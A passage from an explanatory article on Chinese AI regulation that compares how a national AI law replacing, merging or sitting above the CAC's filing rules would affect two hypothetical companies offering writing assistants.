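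The disagreement over who should run the filings is more political. The national AI office proposed in the Academy's model law could end the overlap, but it would have to take over thousands of records and build the expertise the CAC already has. Xu and Zhang prefer to share the work among central and local bodies, which avoids a fight over a new agency but may leave companies as unsure as before about whom to ask.

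An AI law could copy the compromise in existing statutes such as the Personal Information Protection Law, under which the CAC coordinates and other departments supervise within their own fields. Most agencies would probably accept this wording, but it would help companies only if one agency had to accept a filing on behalf of the others. The experts Outlook Weekly interviewed wanted national law to separate the responsibilities of an AI service's providers, deployers and users. Such a law would also have to settle which of them files.

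### Companies A and B under each outcome

Company A runs a writing assistant on an open-weight model that it has fine-tuned, and Company B's writing assistant calls a filed model without changing it. A law's effect on them would depend on its content as well as on what it did to the old rules, so each column of the table rests on an assumption about that content. The law that replaces the rules requires a filing only for high-risk uses, which do not include ordinary writing help. The law that merges them creates one procedure with a long and a short form. The law that keeps the rules and sits above them authorises the present filings without changing them.

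| Duty today | Law replaces the rules | Law merges the filings | Law sits above the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing (A, and probably B) | Vanishes | Merges into the single filing | Stays |
| Generative AI service filing (A) | Vanishes | Becomes the long form | Stays |
| Application registration (B) | Vanishes | Becomes the short form, linked to the supplier's filing | Stays, on a firmer legal basis |
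| Tests of training data and answers (A) | Vanish, unless the law requires a self-assessment | Stay | Stay |
| Labels on generated text (both) | Stay only if the law restates the duty | Stay | Stay |
| Acting on illegal content (both) | Stays under the Cybersecurity Law | Stays | Stays |

Replacement helps both companies here only because of the assumption about high-risk uses. If the law repealed the same rules but put public chatbots on a list of restricted AI, A would need a licence, perhaps before it started fine-tuning. B might need one too, unless the supplier's licence covered the companies that call its model. Even under the more lenient law assumed here, both companies' compliance work could grow if customers used the assistants differently. An assistant that drafts birthday greetings is low-risk under almost any test, but a customer might also use it to decide which job applicants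 to reject.

A merger would save A some paperwork but probably little time, because A would still have to run its tests and wait for an answer. A's worst problem, sampling training data that the original developer never released, would remain unless the law let developers of open-weight models file a model once for everyone who builds on it. B would gain proportionally more, because it could give its supplier's number and describe only its own product and safety measures. If B later fine-tuned the model, officials would still have to decide whether B now needed the long form, but B could add to its existing entry instead of starting again.

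If a law were placed above the existing rules, both companies would keep their numbers and duties, and little would change for them at first. Changes would come when the CAC reissued its rules under the new law. A might then get a deadline for a decision and a right to appeal. B could no longer argue that its registration rested only on a notice, and if the law set its own fines, ignoring the duty could cost B far more than it does now.
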